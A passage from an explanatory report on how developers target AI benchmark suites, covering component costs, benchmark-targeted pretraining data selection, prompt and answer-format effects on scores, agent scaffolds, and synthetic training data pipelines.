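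Publishers also replace components. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, in August 2024, and developers routinely cited it when announcing new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the test increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A developer could reuse its coding environments for the new test, but anything it had fitted closely to the old one lost its value after 18 months.

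### When the average falls and the next component costs more

The reported price of a cloned website makes it possible to sketch how reuse affects both costs. Suppose every simulated program costs $20,000, and the tasks and grader for each component cost another $10,000. A developer targets four components in turn:

| Component | Programs it has to buy | Marginal cost | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
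| Office administration | Email, chat, spreadsheet | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Scheduling | Calendar | $30,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Customer support | None | $10,000 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Chip design | Chip-design program | $30,000 | $140,000 | $35,000 |

Marginal and average cost both fall over the first three components, which fits this view. The fourth component costs three times as much as the third, but the average still falls. A fifth component set in the same office apps would cost $10,000 again. The marginal cost depends on what the new component shares with the earlier ones, and its position matters only because a later component has more earlier ones to share with.

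Developers also choose the order in which they target components. A developer that starts with the components offering the most points per dollar will find the later ones more expensive, even if its tools are excellent. On PostTrainBench, function calling was nearly solved by November 2026, while competition mathematics had gained about ten points.

Better automation mainly lowers the cost of targeting every component, not the cost of later components relative to earlier ones. If AI agents halve the cost of each component, the twentieth may still cost as much as the first. But a developer can target twice as many for the same money, and each component a publisher adds provides half as much protection.

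## The case that targeting enough tests makes a broadly better model

Cheap targeting is a problem only if it raises scores without improving the model. Preparing for a single arithmetic test may produce a model that is good at little else, but preparing for arithmetic, law, bug fixing, office work and medical conversations requires good data on all of them, and gathering varied data is much of what developers do anyway. On this view, targeting a varied enough list is ordinary capability work, even if a suite prompted it. If the list covered everything users want, a developer who targeted it would neglect nothing they want. Real suites cover far less, so the argument depends on whether preparing for many listed tests also improves a model on unlisted ones.

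### More kinds of task in training

The idea has a history in research on instruction following. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues created FLAN by taking a 137-billion-parameter Google model that had learned only to predict text and training it on public datasets rewritten as instructions. They sorted the 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and tested FLAN only on types left out of its training. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

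Wei and colleagues then varied the number of training clusters from one to seven. They held out commonsense reasoning, factual questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven.

The result did not hold for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which got worse on the held-out tasks, possibly because learning roughly 40 training tasks used up their capacity. Training on the same data without the written instructions worked much less well, so part of what carried over was the habit of following instructions, which every held-out task required, rather than broader knowledge.

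In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with reinforcement learning. They built 400 small environments by hand, each of which generates unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a sudoku, and checks the answers with a program. They set 50 aside and trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the rest. Larger collections consistently gave better accuracy on the 50 unseen environments. Extra practice alone does not explain the gain, because even one environment supplies unlimited problems. Three of the four models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so small models can benefit too. Training in a single environment carries over much less, adding only about 3 points on unfamiliar environments in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026).

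The 50 unseen environments resembled the training ones in that all of them pose self-contained problems whose answers a program can check. In a second experiment, which avoids this weakness, Zeng and colleagues took a model that had stopped improving and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average on six outside tests of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.4 points. Continuing its earlier training instead added 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computing. However, Zeng and colleagues chose their environments to teach reasoning, whereas a developer who targets a public suite gets whatever variety its publisher chose.

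### Choosing web text by its likeness to test questions

Researchers at Apple tested what happens when the tests themselves set the target. In July 2025 Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, introduced benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. It filters the web text used in pretraining, the first phase of training. It has four steps:

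1. The developer collects example questions and answers from each test's training set, along with a sample of 10 million web documents. An embedding model turns every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
2. Each test example ranks the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank that any example gives it.
3. A small, fast classifier learns to tell the top tenth of the sample from the rest.
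4. The classifier scores the whole collection, and the developer keeps the best documents until they make up a tenth of the text.

BETR might select a web page that explains why metal feels colder than wood because it resembles one school science question, even if the page is unrelated to the other tests. The best-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the test examples, so BETR finds related documents rather than copies of the questions.

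Leaked answers don't explain the results either. Mizrahi and colleagues filtered one of their two web collections to remove passages that overlapped with the test items, and the average score fell by only 0.2 points. Choosing documents by their similarity to the test items rather than to the training examples raised the average by 0.1 points.

The BETR experiments included more than 500 models, most of them trained to fit curves that predict scores from the amount of training compute. The models in these curves ranged from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. When BETR targeted ten standard tests, models trained on data from the strongest existing filters needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute to reach the same average score on those tests, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much.

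Adding a test also costs very little money with BETR. The ten tests together supplied a little over 14,000 examples, so adding another means embedding roughly 1,400 more and filtering the collection again. The developer doesn't need a new environment, grader or teacher model. The drawback is lower scores on other tests, because text chosen for one test replaces text that would have helped with another.

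### Ten tests in one model

Mizrahi and colleagues measured this tradeoff with models of about 7 billion parameters, each trained on 140 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from the same web collection. They trained ten models on text chosen for a single test, with a different test for each model, one model on text chosen for all ten tests, and one on unfiltered text. The table gives scores as percentages. The scores for text chosen for one test come from the ten single-test models, each on its own test.

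| Test | What it asks for | Unfiltered text | Text chosen for this test | Text chosen for all ten | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 72.3 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 39.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Likely continuation of a scene | 56.1 | 61.5 | 59.9 | 1.6 |
| Lambada | Last word of a passage | 71.2 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 1.5 |
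| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 27.4 | 53.0 | 48.9 | 4.1 |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 78.2 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 1.3 |
| SciQ | Science facts | 94.0 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 33.7 | 48.8 | 40.4 | 8.4 |
| WebQuestions | Facts about people and places | 19.8 | 27.6 | 22.5 | 5.1 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 68.4 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 1.2 |
| Average | | 56.0 | 65.0 | 62.3 | 2.7 |

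Targeting one test at a time raised the score on that test by an average of 9.0 points over unfiltered text. Targeting all ten in one model raised the average by 6.3 points, about 70% of that gain. The 2.7-point difference is far larger than chance would produce, since the average had a standard deviation of only 0.24 when Mizrahi and colleagues repeated a run ten times. The small losses on SciQ and WinoGrande could be noise.

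TriviaQA, WebQuestions and MMLU account for two thirds of the total loss. The shared model kept less than half the gain on TriviaQA and about a third on WebQuestions. Both tests ask for isolated facts, and a model can't recall a fact its training text never mentioned. That may be why scores on these tests drop most when text for other tests takes up part of the training data. MMLU also inflates the gains, because the model trained on unfiltered text scored barely above the 25% it would get by guessing. Without MMLU, the shared model kept 64% of the gain.

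A developer can make up the lost points with more training. The shared model scored 66.5 when trained on ten times as much text. If its score rises by the same amount with every doubling, it would reach 65.0 with a little over four times the original text. That would be a lot of extra training for someone who only wants a model to do well on this suite, but commercial developers already train on far more text than this experiment used.

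Models trained on text chosen for one test also did well on some others. Text chosen for SciQ gave 51.2 on ARC-Challenge, almost the same as text chosen for ARC-Challenge, and it raised MMLU from 27.4 to 47.6. Targeting one science test can therefore bring most of the gain from targeting another. Text chosen for WinoGrande did as well on Lambada as text chosen for Lambada. Text chosen for WebQuestions gave 41.8 on TriviaQA, slightly better than the shared model.

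Targeting a test in one group often lowered scores in another. Text chosen for HellaSwag cut the TriviaQA score to 15.6, less than half the score from unfiltered text, and text chosen for SciQ lowered the Lambada score by 13 points. Five of the ten specialised models had a lower average over all ten tests than the model trained on unfiltered text. Across all ten specialised models, the average was 55.7, against 56.0 for unfiltered text. Targeting a single test usually made a model better at that test but no better overall. The overall improvement came from targeting all ten together, which supports the argument from variety, at least for the listed tests.

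The size of the interference depends on how the developer combines the targets. BETR admits a document that is very close to any one example. When Mizrahi and colleagues instead favoured documents that were fairly close to many examples, the average fell from 62.2 to 58.2. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) applies BETR to six tests with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, giving each test a sixth of the text and merging the selections. Models trained for a single test averaged 48.8 on their own tests, but the model trained for all six averaged 44.4, slightly below the 44.9 from randomly chosen text. A different method, which compares the parts of a neural network that each text activates, fell only from 49.8 to 48.5 with the same equal split, losing about a quarter of its gain over random text. A developer with a better method can therefore target the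 same six tests with much less interference.

### Scores on tests outside the list

To find out whether targeting helps on tests beyond those targeted, Mizrahi and colleagues assembled 39 tests that don't overlap with the ten core tests. These include reading comprehension, arithmetic, logic problems and questions from law school admission exams. The team trained one model on text chosen for the core ten and another on text chosen for the 39, then evaluated both on all the tests. These runs used ten times as much training text as the earlier ones, drawn from two web collections, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC.

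The comparison includes DCLM-Baseline, an established filter that selects text similar to explanatory answers on Reddit and to instruction examples. The table gives average percentage scores.

| Training text | Core ten (RefinedWeb) | Other 39 (RefinedWeb) | Core ten (Nemotron-CC) | Other 39 (Nemotron-CC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
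| Chosen for the other 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| Chosen for the core ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

Targeting the 39 tests supports the argument, since the model also matched or beat the established filter on ten tests that were not targeted. Targeting the core ten gave the best core score, 66.5, but the gain did not carry over to the other 39 tests, where the model scored 44.2, the same as with unfiltered text and 2.1 points below the established filter. With Nemotron-CC, targeting the core ten beat unfiltered text on the 39 but still trailed the established filter by 1.9 points.

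The weakness was greatest in skills that the core ten hardly test. Fifteen of the 39 tests involve arithmetic, logic or manipulating symbols. With text from RefinedWeb, the model prepared for the core ten averaged 20.8 on these fifteen, against 22.5 with unfiltered text and 23.4 with the established filter. In the four other groups of tests, it scored slightly higher than with unfiltered text. Choosing text to suit science, trivia and common sense had apparently removed text useful for learning calculation.

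Mizrahi and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A model prepared for the core ten was worse for other purposes than one trained with a good general filter, even though the ten look varied and researchers commonly use them to judge training data.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found much the same with a simpler filter that keeps documents whose word frequencies resemble those of the target tests. They targeted seven tests and held out four. Scores rose on the seven, while the average on the four stayed close to the average with randomly chosen text. When they gave BETR the same seven targets, it raised the targeted scores but lowered the held-out average. The held-out tests were not especially unusual, since their vocabulary overlapped with that of the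 seven about as much as each of the seven overlapped with the rest.

A good held-out average can also hide losses. In the scaling curves of Mizrahi and colleagues, training on text chosen for the 39 tests took at least twice as much computing as training on unfiltered text to reach the same score on PIQA, a test of everyday physics, and was also less efficient on HellaSwag. A model can improve on most unlisted tests while getting worse at a skill its users need.

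### How varied the list has to be

Mizrahi and colleagues added the 39 tests as targets in two random orders and tracked the average on the core ten. That average barely changed between one target and five, then rose as the list grew to 10, 20 and 39. Both orders and both web collections showed the same pattern. HELM Capabilities has five components, about as many as the lists that brought no gain. Its components differ from these tests, however, so five is not a general threshold.

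The content of the targets also matters. In the smaller runs, Mizrahi and colleagues used BETR to find text resembling particular sources instead of tests. Matching a collection of mathematics problems gave 60.4 on the core ten, close to the 60.9 from matching 39 tests. Matching code from GitHub gave 52.3, well below the score for unfiltered text. Matching six sources together gave 59.6, less than the mathematics problems alone. So a single source can also produce a broadly better model, and adding targets doesn't always help. The advantage of a long list is that the developer doesn't have to know in advance which source will work.

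The 39-test model's scores on its own targets give the view its most direct support. It beat the established filter on those 39 tests by only 0.1 points with text from RefinedWeb and 0.2 with Nemotron-CC. The corresponding gains from targeting the core ten were 1.7 and 1.6. Targeting a long, varied list produced almost the same scores as a good general filter, as one would expect if such targeting amounts to ordinary capability work.

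A publisher worried about gaming could instead conclude that the longer list may have been harder to exploit, since targeting 39 tests gave a developer almost no advantage over a rival with a good general filter. Both readings could be true, and the small gain may also have other causes. Models of this size score poorly on many of the 39 tests, and Mizrahi and colleagues did not balance the number of examples from each one, so the largest tests may have dominated the selection. The established filter was also mildly targeted, because its makers picked their examples of good text by trying candidates and checking benchmark scores.

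Even if targeting varied tests is harmless, a developer needs a reason to do it. A developer judged only on the core ten tests would choose text for those ten and score 66.5, rather than choose it for 39 others and score 65.0. The second model would rank lower, even though it is 2.2 points better on the other tests. A publisher who wants the benefits of variety has to build it into the suite.

### From small models to leading ones

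These results concern the choice of English web text for pretraining, and the full comparison on held-out tests used models of about 7 billion parameters. Mizrahi and colleagues did not test code or other languages, or check whether the differences survive the later phases of training, when developers do much of their targeting.

Larger training runs may suffer less from a narrow list of target tests, because they benefit from a less selective filter, which keeps more text beyond what those tests require. With Nemotron-CC, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best for small computing budgets, and 10% worked best for budgets around the largest in the scaling experiments. The fitted curves predict that 30% would be best with about ten times more computing. On RefinedWeb, the best percentage rose more slowly, to a predicted 10% at the same larger budget. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that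 combining lighter filtering with varied targets could remove the conflict between special and general ability, but they did not train models large enough to find out.

Commercial developers also can't discard so much text, because production models typically train on more than 15 trillion tokens and a tenth of Nemotron-CC is only about 630 billion. Further selection may bring little improvement anyway if the text already suits the tests. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) found no consistent improvement from choosing text for mathematical targets when the training text already resembled them. For a leading developer, filtering web text for a public suite may therefore do less harm and less good than it did in the 7-billion-parameter models.

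## Prompt templates and answer formats: what they add to scores and what they cost

Teaching a model the expected answer format is the part of targeting most likely to take less work per component as a suite grows, because the same fix can work for many components.

### How a right answer can score zero

Evaluation software inserts each question into a prompt template, the fixed wording, labels and spacing around it. It often adds worked examples (other questions with their answers) to show the expected kind of reply. MMLU prompts normally include five. In 2023, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running MMLU and found only small differences between their templates. For instance, two put "Question:" before the question, and one of those also put "Choices:" before the options.

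The programs differed more in how they scored the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a program can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D and count the highest as the model's answer. Or the program can have the model write a reply and check whether it is the right letter. In Hugging Face's illustration, the right letter is the most probable of the four, but the word "Zygote" is more probable than any of them, so the model gets the point only under the first method.

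When a model writes a longer reply, the software also needs an answer extractor, which is code that finds the answer in the text. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example from ARC-Challenge that asks for a runner's average speed. The right answer is B, 5 m/s. Lyu tested the question on Qwen2.5-7B and on a version of it that other researchers had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The trained model puts its answer in `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

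| Model | End of its reply | Extractor that reads only the box | Extractor that reads the box or the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." | Wrong | Right |
| After training | "Anna's average speed is `\boxed{B}`." | Right | Right |

With the box-only extractor, training raised measured accuracy by 30.6 points across 500 ARC-Challenge questions. On the same replies, the gain was 9.8 points with Lyu's own extractor, which reads both forms, and 1.0 with one from the makers of Qwen2.5-Math, which also recognises options written on a line of their own.

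### Format in the published scores of 2023 and 2024

Early work found that prompt format had very large effects on scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the spacing, punctuation, capitals and numbering of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the best and worst typically differed by 7.5 points of accuracy, and in one case by 76 points. On one task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction training did not remove this sensitivity.

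Hugging Face's comparison showed that such choices could also change how models rank on a leaderboard. The third MMLU program, which the Open LLM Leaderboard used at the time, compared the probabilities of whole answers, both the letter and the text after it. The table gives percentage scores for four models.

| Model | Letter probabilities (original program) | Generated letter (HELM) | Whole-answer probabilities (leaderboard) |
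|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B led by more than five points under the first two methods but trailed Falcon-40B under the third. The first two methods gave similar scores, probably because five worked examples had taught the models to reply with a letter. The leaderboard's software has since changed to match the original program.

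*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) tested 25 models with simple, standardised prompts and compared their scores with those the developers had reported. All eight closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored lower than reported, by 3.1 points on average and by 5.0 for Claude 2.1. The 17 open models scored an average of 0.5 points higher than reported.

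Prompts that raise scores may explain part of the gap for closed models, but the standard prompt may also have worked poorly for some of them. Mai and Liang had to reformat it for Claude 2 and tell Claude 3 to answer with only a letter because it kept replying in full sentences.

The clearest case of choosing a favourable prompt was Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Google reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, using a method that had the model reason before answering, and 86.4% for GPT-4, using the ordinary five-example prompt. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the ordinary prompt.

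### Choosing a format and training for one

A developer that publishes its own results can try many formats and report the best. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats with GPT-3.5 for less than $10 per task, so a search over fifty short tests would have cost under $500. They also found that a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so the developer has to repeat the search for each new model. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, laboratories write custom prompts for important benchmarks and don't always disclose them.

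When a publisher runs the suite itself, every model gets the publisher's prompt, so developers can't choose their own. A developer can then only train its model to handle that prompt. Training on a single well-chosen template is a poor way to do this. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a study of models trained with one template or several, found that the best single template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets. It also found that training on more templates improved both the scores and their stability when the wording changed.

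### Rewarding the format and ignoring the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, teaches format and content together. Several teams have separated the two by rewarding a model for the format of its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained six models on mathematics problems in this way, and also trained each model with the usual reward for correct answers (*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*). The table gives average percentage scores on three mathematics tests.

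| Model | Before training | Format reward | Correct-answer reward | Format gain as share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

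The shares are rough because one of the three tests has only 30 questions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the gain from the format reward came within about 15 training steps. Each step used 128 problems with eight attempts at each, so this took about 15,000 attempts and no answer key. Scores then stayed flat for the rest of the run.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a smaller effect in the same 7-billion-parameter model. Rewarding any reply that contained a filled answer box raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. But random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, so a gain on this model doesn't show that it learned anything in particular from the reward. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from such rewards, or got worse.

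Researchers still disagree about why Qwen models respond this way. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists contamination as one explanation. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them correctly, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model may therefore have memorized the test during training. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, Shao and colleagues found that rewards unrelated to the true answer changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, Xin and colleagues report considerable gains on tests from 2025 with a reward that combined format and length.

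Even in the models that gain most, format accounts for only part of the improvement. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) compared a reward for answer format with a reward for correct answers on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model boxed its answers about equally often under both, but scored 7.4 points higher on MATH-500 when trained with the reward for correct answers.

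Much of the gain from format is also available without training. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to write its answers to GSM8K problems after four hash marks. The model scored 11.1% before training and 75.4% after. With an extractor that fell back on the last number in the reply, it would have scored about 71% before training. One worked example in the prompt raised the untrained model's score to 55.5%, more than two thirds of the gain from training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a gain from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what worked examples or step-by-step prompting achieve without training.

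Lyu measured how far format gains spread to tests outside mathematics. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version of it trained on mathematics, publicly available answer extractors showed an average gain of 22.5 points on three multiple-choice tests. With Lyu's extractor, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the apparent gain came from format. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer. But most of these extractors look for a boxed answer first, and those that also search the text show much less format gain. A 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another method showed almost no format gain (about 2%), because the base model already boxed its answers when asked.

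### Does the format reveal ability the model already had?

One argument for this kind of training is that it corrects a score that was too low. GPT-NeoX-20B did no better than guessing on MMLU when it had to pick a letter, but got a third of the questions right when the software compared whole answers. It had evidently learned some of the material but couldn't connect it to the letters.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes a method for preparing models for a benchmark with one labelled question. The method first trains a model on that question to teach it the format, then trains it on the benchmark's other questions without using their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often. After this preparation, models that had done poorly on a test of clinical diagnosis reached roughly the accuracy of doctors.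 On mathematics, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had trained for reasoning initially led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared once every model had been prepared this way. Models trained on the answers of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

The method includes practice on the test's own questions, so it teaches more than a format. A reward for format alone can also change how a model reasons. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in its reasoning in about 65% of its replies. Those replies were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for replies without code. Shao and colleagues found that the format reward, like their other rewards, raised the share of replies with code to around 90%, and the model became more accurate by more often using a method it already had.

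A model that gives the right answer in the wrong layout can lose the point, so training it on the layout makes its score more accurate. This doesn't make the model much more useful to a person, who could already understand a reply like "B) 5 m/s". When Chang and colleagues had people judge which answer each reply gave, Qwen2.5-1.5B's 64-point gain shrank to between 2 and 5 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The format matters more to someone who feeds the replies into other software, provided that the software expects the same format.

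### Current models are less sensitive to layout

Strong recent models lose much less accuracy when a prompt's layout changes than the models of 2023 did. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests without changing the meaning of the questions. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy from each kind of change, in percentage points, averaged over the tests.

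| Model | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Reworded questions | Typos and broken spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 0.8 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.4 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

The first column comes closest to what this section means by format, and both commercial models lost less than two points there. Typos hurt every model, but a publisher's prompt rarely contains them. The figures are worst cases from single runs, so they include some random variation. Small drops can still matter in a close ranking, and Romanou and colleagues found that a single change reordered the models in 63% of cases.

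More recent models may be even less sensitive to wording. *CombEval* (2026) gave models counting problems in two wordings and required them to solve both versions. This lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 0.76% compared with the original wording alone, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more.

### For agents, the scaffold is the format

An agent test uses a scaffold (also called a harness) instead of a prompt template. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out its actions and returns the results. Lambert points out that developers train leading models in their own scaffolds, so a test in a different one can underestimate those models.

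Some scores differ greatly between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified when xAI's scaffold replaced a standard one. In *SWE-Test* (2026), where models look for inputs that trigger a particular part of a program, Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in its maker's scaffold and 3.7% in a neutral one, and Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% and 0%. These percentages are based on few successes, ten and one for Kimi-K2.6 and eight and none for Qwen3.7-Max.

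Small samples are a common weakness of this evidence. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's result by four tasks, but repeating a run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved its result by two.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a much larger comparison, found that the choice of scaffold made little difference to success. It ran three recent open models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) on 642 coding tasks in three general-purpose scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Inkling was the exception, scoring 6 to 8 points lower in one scaffold than in the others. The scaffold had more effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

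The two sets of results are compatible if models now cope with most reasonable scaffolds but still do best in the one they trained in. The effect of the scaffold also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models agreed across scaffolds, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing published research, though both figures have wide uncertainty.

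### What one more format costs

For short-answer tests, the work needed to target another component depends mostly on whether its format is new. Six of the eight tests in Brittlebench, for example, require a letter as the answer. Once a developer has taught a model to answer with a letter, this part of the work is done for all such tests, including any the publisher adds later. A new short-answer format seems to take little more work, since Xin and colleagues got most of their gain from 15,000 attempts.

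The components of current agent suites have fewer formats in common. In the Intelligence Index, the two command-line components share an interface, two others take open answers, and the remaining five each ask for a different kind of output. Training a model to work well in an unfamiliar scaffold requires practice on long tasks, which costs far more than training it to put a final answer in a box. The cost of training on formats therefore rises with the number of different interfaces, and suites built from agent tests have more interfaces per component.

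Training a model to use one answer format can also make it worse at using another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote its answer after four hash marks in 95% of replies when asked to. Chang and colleagues then trained it with a reward for boxed answers. In four of five runs, that figure fell by 35 to 74 points because the model kept boxing its answers, and in the fifth it rose slightly. Extracting only answers that follow hash marks would show a large drop in score, although a more flexible method found almost no difference in the answers. Lambert reports a similar conflict between two public collections of mathematics problems, one with boxed answers and one whose solutions end with "The answer is". Training on both can give worse results than training on either alone.

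This kind of interference is avoidable. Chang and colleagues found hardly any between JSON and XML, two standard data formats, in a model that already handled both well. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* suggests training on many templates at once, so that the model learns to follow whichever one the prompt contains. A developer targeting a whole suite has to include every format anyway. The developer should also check that the answer the model reports matches the one it worked out. In one test by Chang and colleagues, 67 of 500 replies had the right value in a box and a wrong one after the hash marks.

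Teaching a model the answer format raises its score only once. A model that already puts 97% of its answers in the right place can gain at most three more points from format, and a second developer can get the same gain as easily as the first. Once every developer has done so, the format no longer separates their models, as Wang and Heckel found when they prepared every model in the same way. A developer who doesn't do it loses places in the ranking, so each one has to teach the format to keep up. The advantage returns when a publisher introduces an interface that some models have been trained on and others haven't, which is much more likely with a new agent scaffold than with another multiple-choice test.

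## Synthetic data for each known test: what one more component costs

Once a model formats its answers correctly, it can raise its score only by getting more of them right, and developers often use synthetic data for this. A synthetic training set imitates the content of one component, so a developer is more likely to need a new training set for each test than a new format fix.

### From 33 examples to 30,000

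Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI released its Tülu 3 models with their data, code and training recipe. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tülu 3* how they targeted IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. IFEval has about 540 prompts, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), but only 25 types of constraint, all of which are public.

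Preparing a model for a test like this takes six steps:

1. Collect seeds, the sample items that a teacher model will imitate. Lambert and colleagues wrote one or two for each type of constraint, 33 in all. Where a test has a public training set, a developer can take seeds from it.
2. Have the teacher write variants. GPT-4o received a seed and a persona, such as a machine learning researcher, from a collection of about 250,000. Changing the persona keeps the teacher from writing the same few examples repeatedly. GPT-4o also wrote the responses, which gave 29,980 training examples.
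3. Check the answers. A program can count words. For a mathematics problem, a developer can have the teacher solve it several times and keep it only if the solutions agree.
4. Remove near-copies of test items. Lambert and colleagues looked for runs of eight tokens that a training prompt shared with a test item, and counted a match if such runs covered more than half of the item. This can catch a problem in which only the numbers differ. One public mathematics collection lost 11.3% of its examples.
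5. Mix the new examples into the rest of the training data. The IFEval examples made up about 3% of the 939,344 in Tülu 3's first stage of training.
6. Train the model and measure it on the new component and the old ones.

The fourth step matters even if nobody gives the teacher any test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some public base models write out complete test questions, options and answers that appear nowhere in their prompts. A teacher that has memorised a test could do the same when asked to generate new problems.

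Much of the pipeline is reusable, but every step leaves some work for the next component:

| Step | What the developer can reuse | What the next component requires |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Personas, search tools | Sample items and a study of the scoring rule |
| Variants | Teacher model, generation software | New instructions for the teacher and new examples |
| Answer checks | Software that runs code or compares answers | A new grader if the answers are of a new kind |
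| Near-copies | Matching software | A search of old and new data for the new test's items, and of the new data for the old tests' items |
| Mixing | Existing data, training code | New proportions |
| Measurement | Scripts for earlier tests | A script for the new test and another run of the old ones |

Lambert and colleagues used the same personas to produce about 220,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 Python problems. They needed no seeds for these, only new instructions to GPT-4o. *Autodata* (2026) automates more of the work. One AI agent reads sample items and starts three to five others, which write questions that match the samples in difficulty and format. A script then tests the questions on other models.

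A developer may not be able to reuse the examples themselves for its next model. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a small Qwen model learned most from data it had written and least from data written by a model of another family.

### What 100,000 examples cost to write

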